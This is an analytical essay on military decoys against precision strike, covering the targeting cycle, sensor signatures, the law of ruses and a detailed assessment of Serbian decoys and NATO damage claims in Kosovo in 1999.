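# Decoys against precision strike, from Kosovo to Ukraine, and whether decoy AI data centers could work

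## What precision strike has to know, and the ways to mislead it

A military decoy is an object or signal that a defender puts out so that an enemy will mistake it for a real target and attack it. War on the Rocks recounts that in the Second World War, Soviet troops near Moscow set out dummy tanks and fake bridges, and that the British misled Rommel at El Alamein with a fake armored corps. Before D-Day, according to Robitaille (2025), the Allies used inflatable Sherman tanks to suggest a landing at Calais.

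Decoys are an old trick, but more accurate weapons have made them more important. A precision strike uses weapons accurate enough to hit a chosen point, so its success depends mainly on choosing the right point. A guided bomb that lands within a few meters of its aim point will destroy whatever is there, even if it is a plywood decoy. As accuracy improves, the result depends more on what the attacker believes is at the aim point, and the defender can influence that belief. Serbian forces did this to NATO in 1999, and both sides now do it in Ukraine.

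### One tank, six steps

The US military's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides a strike on a battlefield target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the target is a single tank at the edge of a wood.

Finding the tank starts with a first detection, which the manual calls an "emerging target", meaning little more than a detection worth a second look. Staff may pursue it, keep examining it, pass it to slower planners or discard it. The defender can mislead the attacker at this stage by covering the tank with branches, so that the wood seems empty, or by putting a plywood tank in the next field, so that the attacker counts one tank too many.

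To fix the tank, operators turn more sensors on the detection until they have a position precise enough for the weapon, an identification based on observed features, and an estimate of how long the tank will stay there. Any of these can be wrong. *Decoy and Deception Techniques* (Leland and Hanshaw, 1981), a US Army survey of a decade of experiments, sketches a tank under a frame of canvas and tubing that gives it the outline of a truck.

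Someone then has to keep track of the tank until the strike is over. If they lose it, they must usually fix its position again and perhaps find it again. In *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, Puchalla uses American reconnaissance photographs to describe how North Vietnamese missile crews in the 1960s occupied a launch site briefly, then left it. An attacker who had a good picture of the site but wasn't watching it continuously could easily bomb bare ground.

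In the "target" step, staff decide whether to attack. They check that the tank fits the commander's aims and that the law of war and the rules of engagement allow the attack, estimate the harm to civilians, and pick a weapon. Deception at this step misleads them about whether the target is worth hitting or whether they are allowed to hit it. North Vietnamese supply troops buried fuel tanks at random in a cemetery, and Puchalla guesses that they expected American crews to avoid bombing graves. A decoy, by contrast, works only if staff believe that the plywood tank is worth a missile.

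During the engagement, the crew keeps checking the target's identification until the weapon lands, so a defender still has a chance to interfere. One device in Leland and Hanshaw's survey, ten feet on a side, burned solid rocket propellant to produce a large heat source within a second or two. Its engineers meant it mainly to counter missiles fired from aircraft.

The last step is damage assessment, which means working out what the weapon hit and how badly. The first assessment only confirms the impact and gives a rough estimate of the damage. The manual advises against recommending another attack on that basis, though a commander may order one after a confirmed miss. If the attacker wrongly believes a tank is destroyed, the tank gains some safety. If the attacker hits a plywood decoy and records a destroyed tank, that is a false kill, meaning a decoy strike or a miss recorded as the destruction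 of a real target. In August 1964, North Vietnamese naval crews tried to cause the first error by lighting smoke pots aboard their vessels so that pilots would think the vessels were already on fire. Puchalla judges that this worked quite well. Someone tried a similar deception at Hoa Lac airfield by painting bomb craters on the runway, but study of the photographs exposed it because painted craters cast no shadow and show no depth in a stereo pair.

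A mistake at one step carries into the next. Once an analyst has labeled the plywood a tank, the lawyers and weapons planners mostly ask whether a tank in that place is a proper target, and it may well be. The manual also allows a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons to carry out the whole sequence. That saves time, which matters when a tank may drive off, but it probably also means that nobody else checks the identification.

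### Concealment, disguise and decoys

Writers on the subject use their terms loosely. Puchalla complained that "camouflage" had come to cover every sort of deception, and Leland and Hanshaw's glossary lists the decoy as a method of camouflage. The methods are easier to tell apart by what is really there and what the attacker believes about it. With concealment, a real tank is there and the attacker doesn't notice it. With disguise, the attacker notices a real tank but takes it for something else, such as a truck. With a decoy, there is no working tank, but the defender has led the attacker to believe there is one.

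Netting over a tank is concealment. The North Vietnamese used disguise when they stacked supplies in a rectangle beside a road and put a thatched roof on top so that the pile looked like a house. Other cases are harder to classify.

An attacker who bombs a barracks after the troops have left is working from old information. The barracks was not a decoy, because nobody set it up to attract a bomb. It becomes one if the defender leaves a few trucks in the yard, keeps the stoves lit and sends a man across the parade ground every hour. These signs create a pattern of life, the routine activity that an observer expects to see around a target. A ruined barracks can also hide real weapons. Some of the North Vietnamese missile sites in Puchalla's photographs stood inside barracks areas that bombing had already wrecked, where a photo interpreter had little reason to look again.

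A wrecked tank in the open is harder to classify. Because it is a real tank, its shape and metal are more convincing than any copy's. If it sits where it burned because nobody had a recovery vehicle, it is simply a wreck, and an attacker who hits it again has made a mistake that the defender did nothing to encourage. If a crew drags it into a firing position and throws a net over it, it is a decoy. If an officer leaves it in place because pilots keep bombing it, it is also a decoy by the definition above, though it seems a marginal one. The three wrecks look alike from the air, so two honest counts of "decoys hit" in the same campaign can differ depending on how each counter classified wrecks.

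A real launcher parked among decoys is protected by the copies around it. It is neither concealed nor disguised, since it is in plain view and the attacker may suspect exactly what it is. It becomes disguised if the crew alters it to resemble the copies. Leland and Hanshaw describe kits that disguised a real Kiowa scout helicopter as its own decoy. A cheap copy could never look as good as a Kiowa, so the engineers degraded the real helicopter's appearance until a cheap copy could match it. At 300 meters, observers could not tell the two apart by eye. In 1975 prices, the disguise kit would have cost about $250 and the decoy $381.

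An even cheaper trick on the Army's list was to put up a standard camouflage net with nothing underneath. The empty net imitates concealment, so it works only if the enemy has learned that nets usually cover something.

### Signatures, and the sensors that pick them up

A target's signature is whatever it gives off or reflects that a sensor can pick up, such as its shape, heat, radar echo, or radio signals. A tank has several signatures, and each kind of sensor can detect only some of them.

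Cameras on satellites, aircraft and drones record reflected light. They offer the most detail, and an interpreter can use a tank's shadow and the tracks on the ground as evidence, as well as its outline. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear line of sight. Some film and sensors also record near-infrared light, just beyond visible red, which living leaves reflect strongly and many green paints do not, so the Army's standard camouflage net of the 1970s matched foliage in that band. A human observer in an aircraft is easier to fool than a camera. A copy of an M60 tank made of aluminum tubes and nylon, weighing about 100 kilograms, generally deceived airborne observers at ranges down to 500 meters.

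Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that objects give off, so they work at night. An engine that has just been running stands out against cool ground, but a nylon decoy tank has no engine to produce that heat. To imitate engine heat, Army engineers built a jeep simulator from propane-heated modules, with timers to switch it on and off, presumably because a real jeep warms up and cools down over a day.

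Imaging radar, usually called synthetic aperture radar, sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. It works through cloud and in darkness. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles return an especially strong echo, and a tank has many of them. A corner reflector produces the same effect with a few panels of metal-coated mesh on a folding frame. Leland and Hanshaw describe one that weighed about a pound, cost $40 in 1977, and returned as much radar energy as a tank.

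Radar can also be used to detect movement. A moving vehicle returns an echo at a slightly shifted frequency, and the radar's processor keeps the shifted echoes and discards the rest. The operator sees moving dots on a map of a very wide area, with little to indicate what each one is. A parked tank does not appear. Engineers made a stationary corner reflector register as a large moving target by adding electronic switches that altered its echo. The prototype was not cheap or easy to deploy in large numbers.

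Radio interception doesn't require the attacker to send out a pulse. Receivers pick up transmissions from radios and radars, and bearings taken from two or more places cross at the transmitter. Often the position only tells other sensors where to look. Soldier Systems describes an American unit that plays the enemy for other US forces. It intercepts radio traffic to locate and classify likely targets, then sends drones to confirm them. Sometimes the intercepted signals are enough for an attack. Robitaille recounts how Russian forces detected the signals of two Ukrainian battalions near Zelenopillya in 2014 and destroyed them.

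Fidelity is how closely a decoy copies the signatures of the real thing. Robitaille wants a decoy to reproduce the visual, thermal, radar and electromagnetic signatures together. That is the right standard against an enemy who has every sensor and time to use them all, but many decoys have needed far less. A decoy only has to copy the signatures measured by the sensors the enemy actually points at it. Without a heat sensor, for example, an enemy can't detect that the heat signature is missing.

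Two decoys that the US Army tested in the 1970s show how much this affects a decoy's cost. To imitate a floating military bridge, Army engineers set corner reflectors on inflated truck inner tubes and roped them together. This looked like a bridge on radar, but anyone with binoculars could have seen that it was a line of inner tubes. The decoy of a HAWK anti-aircraft battery was meant to fool several kinds of sensor. A German contractor developed it for the West German army, and the US Army used a version modified for its own generators. Its nine full-size inflatable pieces reflected radar like metal, and the set also imitated the heat of a working generator and had an antenna that turned. Raytheon, the main contractor for the real HAWK, built a separate transmitter to imitate the battery's radar signals. The inflatable set cost $53,000 in 1975, and seven people needed an hour and seventeen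 minutes to put it up.

Whether a decoy works depends as much on who is looking, and for how long, as on the instrument. Puchalla found that a very crude replica may fool a pilot passing at speed, while only the best copies, complete with the usual surroundings of the real installation, will mislead a photo interpreter at a desk. A decoy needed for an hour can be cruder than one needed for a month. A decoy also has to be noticed without looking as if it was meant to be. The North Vietnamese partly camouflaged some of their dummy guns, which were wooden frames with poles for barrels, to make them more convincing.

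The defender has to fool whichever sensors the enemy chooses to use. A decoy that fools only radar works until the enemy sends a drone to look at it, and attackers routinely use one sensor's detection to decide where to point the next. Even a decoy exposed this way has used up one of the enemy's drone flights.

### Why decoys are lawful

The law of war explicitly permits decoys. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, allows "ruses of war" and lists decoys, camouflage, mock operations and misinformation as examples. It also forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender is perfidy, and so is feigning wounds or civilian status in order to kill.

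Khachatryan's *The Tin Can Ruse* (Lieber Institute, 2026) distinguishes perfidy, deception that exploits confidence in legal protection, from a ruse, which exploits ordinary expectations about the battlefield. A dummy launcher is far from perfidy because it invites attack. Biggerstaff makes this point in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) about Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers, which look like lawful military targets to Russian crews and claim no protection.

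Disguise can come closer to breaking the law of war. A crew that disguises its launcher as a civilian bread van and then fires from it is feigning civilian status, or close to it. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks a separate rule, Article 38, even if no one dies as a result.

Ruses are also subject to a condition. *Deception (Rules 57–65)*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, states as a rule of customary law that a ruse must not break any other rule of the law of war. Biggerstaff gives the example of fighting in the enemy's uniform, which is not perfidy, since the law does not protect enemy soldiers from attack, but is forbidden by another rule. States still disagree about exactly what the ban on perfidy covers. The United States, which has not joined the protocol, holds that the customary ban covers killing and wounding but not capture. That dispute does not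 affect the legality of decoys such as plywood tanks.

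## Serbian decoys in Kosovo, 1999

On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro, to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end the violence against ethnic Albanians in the Serbian province of Kosovo. The campaign, Operation Allied Force, lasted 78 days. NATO's governments had ruled out an invasion, so the aircraft operated without ground troops. Some bombed fixed targets such as bridges, barracks and power stations. Others hunted the tanks, guns and armored vehicles of the Yugoslav Third Army, which had scattered across Kosovo. Most of the decoys were used against the aircraft hunting the Third Army.

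When NATO troops entered Kosovo in June, they found far fewer wrecks than the pilots had reported, and many fakes. Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces, sent a team made up mostly of US Air Force officers to examine the bombed sites. In May 2000, Newsweek published an account of their findings that quoted one member as saying "we were spoofed a lot." The best-known decoy stories come from that article and from newspaper reports published in the summer of 1999, and some changed as they were retold.

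### What the army built

The evidence is strongest for fake guns. Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defense secretary and the country's senior military officer, printed a photograph of one in their report to Congress on the war. Clark's investigators described artillery made of long black logs on old truck wheels. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study that the US Air Force commissioned from the research institute RAND, also describes wood-burning stoves with their chimneys tilted to look like gun barrels. Lambeth seems to have taken the stoves from a Los Angeles Times report, so the evidence for them is less direct. Logs and stoves both imitate how a gun looks to the eye and the camera. From a great height, a gun looks like a dark line on a small carriage, and a log casts much the same shadow as a barrel.

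Dejevsky (2000) summarized the Newsweek article for The Independent in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, and described its log guns as log tanks. Newsweek's description does not support this.

The fake tanks that Lambeth lists were made of milk-carton material, card with a thin metal lining. Clark's investigators described a copy of an SA-9, a vehicle that carries small anti-aircraft missiles, that used the same material. The copy was two-thirds of full size, but one analyst thought it would have looked perfect from three miles up. The metal lining may also have returned some radar echo, though Lambeth does not say that was its purpose. Business Insider's *Russia's fake tanks in Ukraine aren't always convincing* (2023), which draws on New York Times reporting from 1999, describes tanks of wood and plastic sheeting wrapped in camouflage netting. The netting would have helped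 hide poor workmanship.

Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* (1999) reported that Western officers also found real but obsolete tanks and vehicles among the bombed equipment, some of them on blocks. It is unclear whether soldiers had set these out as bait or simply left them where they stood.

The builders used the sun to fool sensors that detect heat. Lambeth reports that some decoys held containers of water, which warmed up during the day and imitated the heat of a vehicle or a recently fired gun. Business Insider describes trays of water and metal plates. The method is physically sound, because water loses heat slowly and stays warmer than wood or soil after sunset, but it needs sunshine, and Kosovo had little that spring. Both accounts go back to press reports, and neither shows that a NATO heat sensor detected the water, so the containers probably existed but their effect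 is unknown.

The most famous decoy is a bridge. According to Newsweek, Serbian troops protected a real bridge by stretching polyethylene sheeting across the river 300 yards upstream, and NATO "destroyed" the sheeting many times. Earlier, in June 1999, The Times (1999) quoted sources in KFOR, the NATO-led force that had just moved into Kosovo, describing similar decoys: dummy bridges with strips of black plastic laid across fields as roads, and dummy tanks beside them. The plastic imitated only shape and color, so it could deceive only someone looking at visible light. But a tank beside a road and a bridge looks more plausible than one alone in a field. Cohen and Shelton judged that Serbian deception largely failed to protect bridges and other important fixed sites.

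An unnamed Yugoslav military official described two further methods to Robert Fisk, a reporter for The Independent (*How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, 1999). He said that missile crews fired, drove their launchers away and put mock-ups in their place. He also said that the army moved its equipment every 12 hours, because NATO needed at least that long to identify a firing position from reconnaissance photographs and send aircraft back to bomb it. Cohen and Shelton's report includes a photograph of a fake missile launcher, so at least the mock-ups are well attested. The 12-hour figure comes only from the official, who had an interest in making the army look clever.

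The same official explained why reservists had painted colored rectangles on the road surfaces of bridges and burned tires beside them. Army technicians had taken apart an unexploded American Tomahawk cruise missile and concluded that it steered partly by heat. They thought that the burning tires would give off more heat than the bridge and that the different colors would give off different amounts. Fisk reported that many bridges in southern Kosovo still had their red, yellow, purple and green rectangles, so there is good evidence that the painting took place. The reasoning behind it looks mistaken, because the Tomahawks of 1999 navigated by satellite, by comparing terrain height with a stored map, and by matching a camera's view of the ground with a stored picture. Paint might conceivably have disturbed the camera, but there is no evidence that it saved a bridge.

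There is no good source for another popular story, that Serbian crews pointed open microwave ovens at the sky to attract NATO's radar-seeking missiles. Neither Lambeth nor Cohen and Shelton include ovens among the decoys they describe, and Fisk's official, who was happy to boast, did not mention them either. Somebody may have tried it, but an oven makes a poor copy of a missile battery's radar because its radiation is weak, unfocused and at a different frequency.

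### Why crude copies were good enough

NATO's pilots flew high because Yugoslavia had many weapons that could hit low-flying aircraft. According to *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), the shoulder-fired SA-7 missile reached about 1,500 to 1,800 meters, the Yugoslav army's twin 30-millimeter cannon was effective to about 3,000, and the SA-9 missile reached 3,500. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, therefore told his pilots to stay above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 meters), where only the larger SA-6 missile could reach them. Lambeth notes that NATO relaxed this limit from mid-April, letting pilots who searched for targets go down to 5,000 feet and those dropping unguided bombs to 8,000.

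The hull of a T-55, a common Yugoslav tank, is about six and a half meters long. Seen from 4,600 meters directly above, it spans about a sixth of the width of the full moon, so pilots searched with binoculars. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes using a commercial 20-power pair while flying an A-10, a US ground-attack aircraft. In theory, 20-power binoculars bring the tank to an apparent distance of 230 meters. The nine-power pairs that Lambeth mentions bring it to about 500 meters, roughly the distance at which the US Army's nylon copy of an M60 tank still fooled observers in aircraft. A log on truck wheels was a much worse copy, and a pilot with the stronger binoculars and plenty of time could probably have recognized it. But pilots looked at an angle, through haze, from a moving jet, and rarely for long.

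Cloud often prevented NATO pilots from seeing the ground at all. According to Cohen and Shelton, it covered more than half the sky over 70 percent of the time and allowed unimpeded strikes on only 24 of the 78 days. NATO canceled 3,766 planned flights because of the weather. Cloud also left pilots less time to check whether a target was a decoy and made it harder to get a second look.

Pilots also had few instruments for checking targets. Haun's A-10 had no satellite navigation and no targeting pod, the stabilized camera that later let pilots study the ground in close-up. Pilots plotted targets in the cockpit on old Army paper maps. Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that could detect moving vehicles over a wide area, could not see into many of Kosovo's valleys, and it had little to detect because the Serbian army stayed still. The best instrument was the Predator, a slow drone with a magnifying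 video camera. It flew lower than the manned aircraft and could watch a target for longer. Haun found it valuable but rarely available, partly because commanders often wanted it for other work, such as watching refugees.

The wait between seeing a target and bombing it also favors decoys, because after six hours a real gun may be in the next valley, while a decoy made of logs is still where it was photographed. In Kosovo, information passed from a sensor to a controller to a pilot, often with a request for permission along the way. Nardulli and colleagues found that this chain was often slow enough for Yugoslav vehicles to move before the bombs came. A Dutch general told Lambeth that nothing frustrated aircrews more than orbiting for hours and finally getting clearance to attack a tank that had left.

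The rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a pilot may attack, probably had a similar effect. NATO required positive identification of every target and forbade attacks on military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. It tightened the rules after its aircraft bombed a column near Djakovica in April and killed dozens of refugees. Lambeth thinks these restrictions hampered the hunt far more than the height limit did. Pilots could still attack an obvious military target, such as a tank in the open, without further permission, but they had to ask the operations center in Italy about anything doubtful, and they often ran low on fuel before the answer came. A pilot would therefore need permission to attack a real tank beside a farmhouse but not a carton tank in a meadow. The rules were meant to protect civilians, but they must have steered some bombs toward targets that were easy to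 see and far from houses.

Finally, the Yugoslav army did not need its tanks to do anything a decoy could not do. With no NATO troops on the border ready to attack, the tanks had no need to block roads, mass for a battle or shoot. Crews switched off their engines to save fuel and waited. British Harrier pilots reported that "there was nothing moving around at all during the daytime." A tank that sits cold and still under a net for a week has almost no pattern of life for a decoy to imitate. Staying put made the Third Army's tanks easy to copy, much as American engineers made a Kiowa helicopter easy to copy by disguising it as its own decoy.

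### Scattering, hiding and moving out

Decoys were a small part of how the Yugoslav army survived the bombing, and it had begun its other measures well beforehand. Nardulli and colleagues trace the dispersal to the spring of 1998, when Yugoslav units fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, the ethnic Albanian guerrilla force, split into battle groups of company or battalion size. A typical company group had its infantry, a platoon or two of tanks, a few guns or heavy mortars, and some light anti-aircraft weapons. Junior officers therefore had months of practice operating apart from one another before the NATO campaign. The general commanding US air forces in Europe later recalled that during the peace talks of early March 1999, American officers watched 40,000 troops mass and move into Kosovo and could do nothing to stop them. By the time the bombing started, the units had spread out.

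Serbian forces hid in whatever cover they could find. Lambeth mentions barns, churches and forests, and Cohen and Shelton add tunnels, caves, schools, factories and monasteries. Troops moved at night or in bad weather, in small convoys, sometimes among civilian traffic. Survey teams who questioned witnesses after the war learned that soldiers had put missile launchers underground and thrown rugs over fuel trucks. Crews had disguised some tanks in the fields as haystacks and other armored vehicles as trees. They also used smoke generators, often successfully, against laser-guided bombs, because smoke scatters the laser beam.

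The army hardly needed its heavy vehicles to expel civilians. Haun watched from the air as Serbian troops took civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules put off limits to attack, and drove them from village to village. A few soldiers with rifles in a stolen car could empty a settlement. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), another RAND study, reports that by early June Yugoslav forces had driven an estimated 90 percent of Kosovo's Albanians from their homes, either out of the province or elsewhere within it.

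Haun's own record shows how dangerous it was to move in daylight. On April 8 a Predator spotted a small group of armored vehicles on a road near his position. Haun found them by eye, fired one missile and destroyed a self-propelled howitzer, a gun on a tracked chassis. It was the only moving vehicle he attacked in 28 missions. When he returned to the site in 2010, villagers confirmed the strike and told him that the ammunition inside had exploded and caused heavy casualties.

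The air defense crews hid too. They kept most of their radars off, because an operating radar attracts missiles that home in on its signal. Typically they fired three missiles at the rough height and course of an aircraft and hoped that one would burst close enough. They fired hundreds of missiles and shot down only two NATO aircraft. But the surviving launchers and guns kept NATO's pilots at heights where a carton tank could pass for a real one. The decoys would have been much less useful if NATO had destroyed the air defenses in the first week and sent its pilots down to look.

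The army also moved out of its buildings. Yugoslavia had spent decades preparing for a Soviet attack with bunkers, scattered stores and spare communication lines. Cohen and Shelton state that the troops left most barracks before the war. Short believed all the fixed military targets his aircraft struck had been empty for a long time, and the Third Army's commander, General Pavkovic, confirmed he had moved his soldiers and equipment out of the command posts he expected NATO to hit. Fisk drove 400 miles through the province and saw numerous barracks that cruise missiles had flattened, apparently with nobody inside. Hosmer cites an estimate that NATO destroyed 60 percent of the Third Army's buildings and other fixed facilities in Kosovo, but because the troops had moved out, the bombing was far less damaging than it looked.

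Many of these empty buildings may not have deceived NATO. The Yugoslav army complained that NATO had bombed the military headquarters buildings in central Belgrade despite knowing for weeks that they were empty. Postwar inspectors found, however, that communication sites civilians also used still held most of their equipment when NATO bombed them, presumably because nobody could move it without cutting off the service.

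Hiding worked less well for aircraft. Fisk's official described MiG-29 fighters parked at night among trees, farm machinery and metal sheeting beside a motorway, and at least six older MiG-21s spent the war in an underground base near Pristina. But Yugoslavia's arms declarations, which Hosmer cites, show it lost 11 MiG-29s and 30 MiG-21s. Fighters are hard to disguise and of little use away from runways, whose locations NATO knew.

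### What kept the army intact

Much of the Yugoslav army survived because NATO never attacked it. Hosmer notes that NATO made no attempt to strike the dispersed units of the First Army in Serbia or the Second Army in Montenegro. Yugoslavia declared 1,029 tanks at the start of 1999. Estimates put about 300 to 400 of them in Kosovo, and the decoys there had nothing to do with the survival of the rest.

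None of the three RAND studies treats decoys as the main reason the air strikes did so little damage to the Third Army. Nardulli and colleagues conclude that dispersal, concealment and sparing use of the air defenses were enough to defeat a campaign that relied on aircraft alone. They attribute the poor results of strikes on ground forces to cloud, rugged terrain, slow targeting, strict rules and the height at which aircraft flew, without mentioning decoys. Hosmer mentions dummy targets once, in a long list that also includes hardened bunkers and the use of civilians as cover. Lambeth describes the decoys in most detail but gives more weight to other factors. He blames the fruitless patrols over Kosovo largely on the lack of a ground threat, and calls the army's refusal to make itself an easy target perhaps as decisive as any other single factor.

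The timing also suggests that the army was surviving by hiding before decoys became numerous. At the end of the third week, NATO's analysts could not confirm the destruction of a single Yugoslav tank or military vehicle, although Haun's howitzer suggests that they missed at least one. Haun remembers the decoys multiplying as the war went on. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the weather was bad in those weeks and NATO made the ground forces a priority target only toward the end of them. Clark's survey later counted only 25 decoys among 974 hits. If that figure is roughly right, decoys absorbed a small share of the bombs.

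There is a strong case that Yugoslav armor could stay hidden because no ground threat forced it into the open. The war tested this only once, and only partially, and the result is disputed. In late May the Kosovo Liberation Army attacked from Albania around Mount Pastrik. Admiral James Ellis, the NATO operational commander, told the Pentagon afterward that air strikes worked against Yugoslav armor only once this offensive had forced it to come out and mass. Hosmer disagrees. He found that B-52s had bombed the battlefield heavily, but that it showed surprisingly little damage to Yugoslav forces when it was examined, and that claims of massed targets generally did not hold up. The guerrillas were lightly armed and advanced only a few miles, so perhaps they never threatened the Yugoslav army enough to force its tanks into the open. A NATO invasion would have been a harder test, and Hosmer thinks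 an army that stayed so scattered would have had little ability to organize a defense.

It is also unclear whether the decoys became less effective over time. Cohen and Shelton wrote that Serbian deception had much less impact once NATO forces learned to deal with it, but they were defending their own campaign to Congress and gave no figures. Haun, who does not dispute that the strikes on ground forces failed, remembers each side adapting to the other so quickly that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

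## How many of NATO's hits in Kosovo were decoys

After the war, NATO analysts reviewed 1,955 reports in which pilots said they had hit a vehicle or gun in Kosovo, and concluded that 25 of those strikes had hit decoys. Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) defended their work, but the figure is hard to trust because the analysts also counted hundreds of strikes as successful at places where nobody found a wreck. Some of those strikes may have hit decoys too, or nothing.

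### Four counts of the damage

On June 10, 1999, as the Serbian withdrawal began, Cohen and Shelton gave reporters the Pentagon's estimate. Six days later General Pavkovic announced a far lower one. Clark released a revised NATO count in September, and in May 2000 Newsweek printed figures from a draft report by Clark's survey team.

| Count | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | What the numbers cover |
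|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Targets hit, with the damage unspecified |
| General Pavkovic, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | Losses the army admitted |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | "Successful strikes"; tanks include self-propelled guns |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks on the ground |

NATO also listed 339 other military vehicles, which brings its September total to 974.

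Pavkovic's numbers are even lower than they look. Hosmer notes that Pavkovic blamed NATO aircraft for only seven of the 13 tanks, and that 19 of the 27 guns were anti-aircraft guns. Pavkovic also claimed that 34 NATO aircraft were shot down, when the real figure was two, so his word alone is weak evidence.

Newsweek's 14 tanks and NATO's 93 contradict each other less than they appear to in the table. *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry, 2000), the Newsweek article, described a team of 30 experts who spent weeks searching bomb sites by helicopter and on foot. They found the wrecks of 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. NATO added the two together to get 26, according to Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000). Those 26 are part of the 93, and the dispute is over the other 67, for which the team found no wrecks.

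Barry accused senior officers of burying the team's draft because Clark and the Air Force disliked it. Stephen Aubin, who wrote the *14 Tanks* article, replied that the draft was only a working paper and that the Army, the Navy and congressional auditors had access to it. The team's deputy leader told Aubin that its job was to examine the equipment that remained, not to count successful strikes. Barry insisted that Clark had sent the team to check the Serbian claims. Whether or not officers buried the draft, counting wrecks is different from counting successful strikes, and neither gives the number of tanks destroyed.

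### What NATO accepted as a successful strike

Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force led the September study, the Kosovo Strike Assessment. About 200 people worked on it for nine weeks, with no new fieldwork in Kosovo. They began with each pilot's report and looked for at least one other source to support it, such as cockpit video, photographs taken after the strike, a forward air controller's account or a witness. If a pilot claimed a hit within two nautical miles of another, they logged it as a multiple strike, which reduced double counting.

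As Nardulli and colleagues describe it, a strike counted as successful if an aircraft put a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. A hit on a tank counted whether the tank burned or drove off with a scratched hull. A good decoy appears to be a valid target, so a hit on one would also count unless somebody found out what it was.

Some of the second sources could not have exposed a decoy. For 55 percent of the validated strikes, the analysts had only one source besides the pilot. In Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), Barry wrote that in just over four in ten of these cases, that source was a flash recorded by a missile-warning satellite. That would be about 22 percent of all the validated strikes, or more than 200. A flash shows that a bomb went off, but not whether it hit a real gun or a decoy made of logs. Aubin replied that Corley considered the single-source cases "definitive"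 because the second source was strong enough to remove all doubt. Aubin did not address the flashes, which were Barry's main complaint. Another source on Hosmer's list was a photograph taken before the strike that the pilot confirmed. A pilot could honestly confirm such a photograph even if it showed a decoy.

A false kill is recorded when a pilot misjudges the target or the hit and the people who check the report accept it. Haun, the A-10 pilot, misjudged a target without any decoy being involved. On May 11, 1999, a Predator drone saw Serbian vehicles moving into a large building. A-10s strafed it and reported yellowish-green smoke. The next day Haun found a similar metal building near the village of Viti, with muddy tracks leading to it from earth berms like those that sheltered Serbian tanks. He bombed it, Turkish F-16s followed, and the same smoke rose from the fire. He believed for eleven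 years that he had destroyed Serbian armor. When he visited in 2010, the family who owned the building told him that the tanks had been there but had left the day before the strike. The bombs had killed the family's sheep. Cockpit video of such a strike would have supported the pilot's report, since the bombs did hit the building he had aimed at.

### The 181 tank strikes

The best evidence on decoys is NATO's breakdown of the 181 strikes that pilots claimed on tanks and self-propelled guns, which Clark presented at a September briefing (Castle, 1999, *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*). Corley's analysts attributed nine of these strikes to decoys. They matched 26 to wrecks, validated another 67 from other evidence, set aside 19 as duplicate reports, and could not confirm 60.

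At least 9 of the 181 strikes, or 5 percent, hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the figure rises to 69, or 38 percent. Excluding duplicates, the range is 6 to 43 percent. The upper limits assume that the 67 validated strikes really hit tanks. If those had hit decoys too, the share would reach 75 percent of all 181 strikes, though neither Barry nor Aubin suggests anything like that.

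The true share of decoys is probably closer to 5 percent than to 38. Many of the 60 unconfirmed strikes were probably misses. Barry wrote that NATO used 956 weapons against these tank targets and that only 40 of them were guided. Aubin countered that guided weapons accounted for 81.7 percent of the tank kills. That would be about 76 of the 93 tanks, which 40 weapons could hardly have destroyed, so one of the two figures must be wrong or cover something different. If Barry was right, most of these attacks were not precision strikes, and an unguided bomb dropped from a great height can easily miss a real tank. The survey team also visited nearly every site, and a decoy gun made of logs leaves behind scorched logs and truck wheels, which searchers on foot would have a fair chance of noticing. Some evidence must have been lost, though, because plastic and card burn and villagers were already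 using the craters as garbage pits.

Aubin gave the pilots more credit, calling the 60 unconfirmed strikes probable hits. This is hard to reconcile with Barry's report that Air Force staff in Europe found only 124 of the 181 claims plausible and that NATO's analysis center accepted 110.

The breakdown may also explain why the Pentagon's June figure was higher. Adding the 19 duplicates and nine decoys to the 93 successful strikes gives 121, close to the "around 120" tanks that Shelton had announced. *NATO* (CBS News, 1999), an Associated Press report, attributes the revision to repeat hits and decoys. If the match is not a coincidence, about one in thirteen of the tanks on the June list was a decoy, and the September review removed those decoys from the count.

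### Twenty-five decoys, out of how many strikes?

Air Force Magazine reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or 2.3 percent. But NATO's four published categories add up to 974, and the magazine does not explain the difference. The larger number is probably the count of pilots' reports that a second source supported, before the analysts removed repeat hits and decoys. The 128 extra strikes would then be 103 repeat hits and the 25 decoys. This would also fit Corley's statement that his team had validated more than half of the pilots' reports, since 1,102 is 56 percent of the 1,955 reports, while 974 is slightly less than half. This is a reconstruction, but the share of decoys is between 1 and 3 percent whichever total is right.

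The guns are a bigger problem for this count. Nine of the 25 decoys were among the tank strikes, which leaves 16 among nearly 1,800 other claims, or less than 1 percent. Yet fake guns are the best-documented decoys of the war, so it would be strange if pilots had mistaken decoys for tanks five times as often as for anything else.

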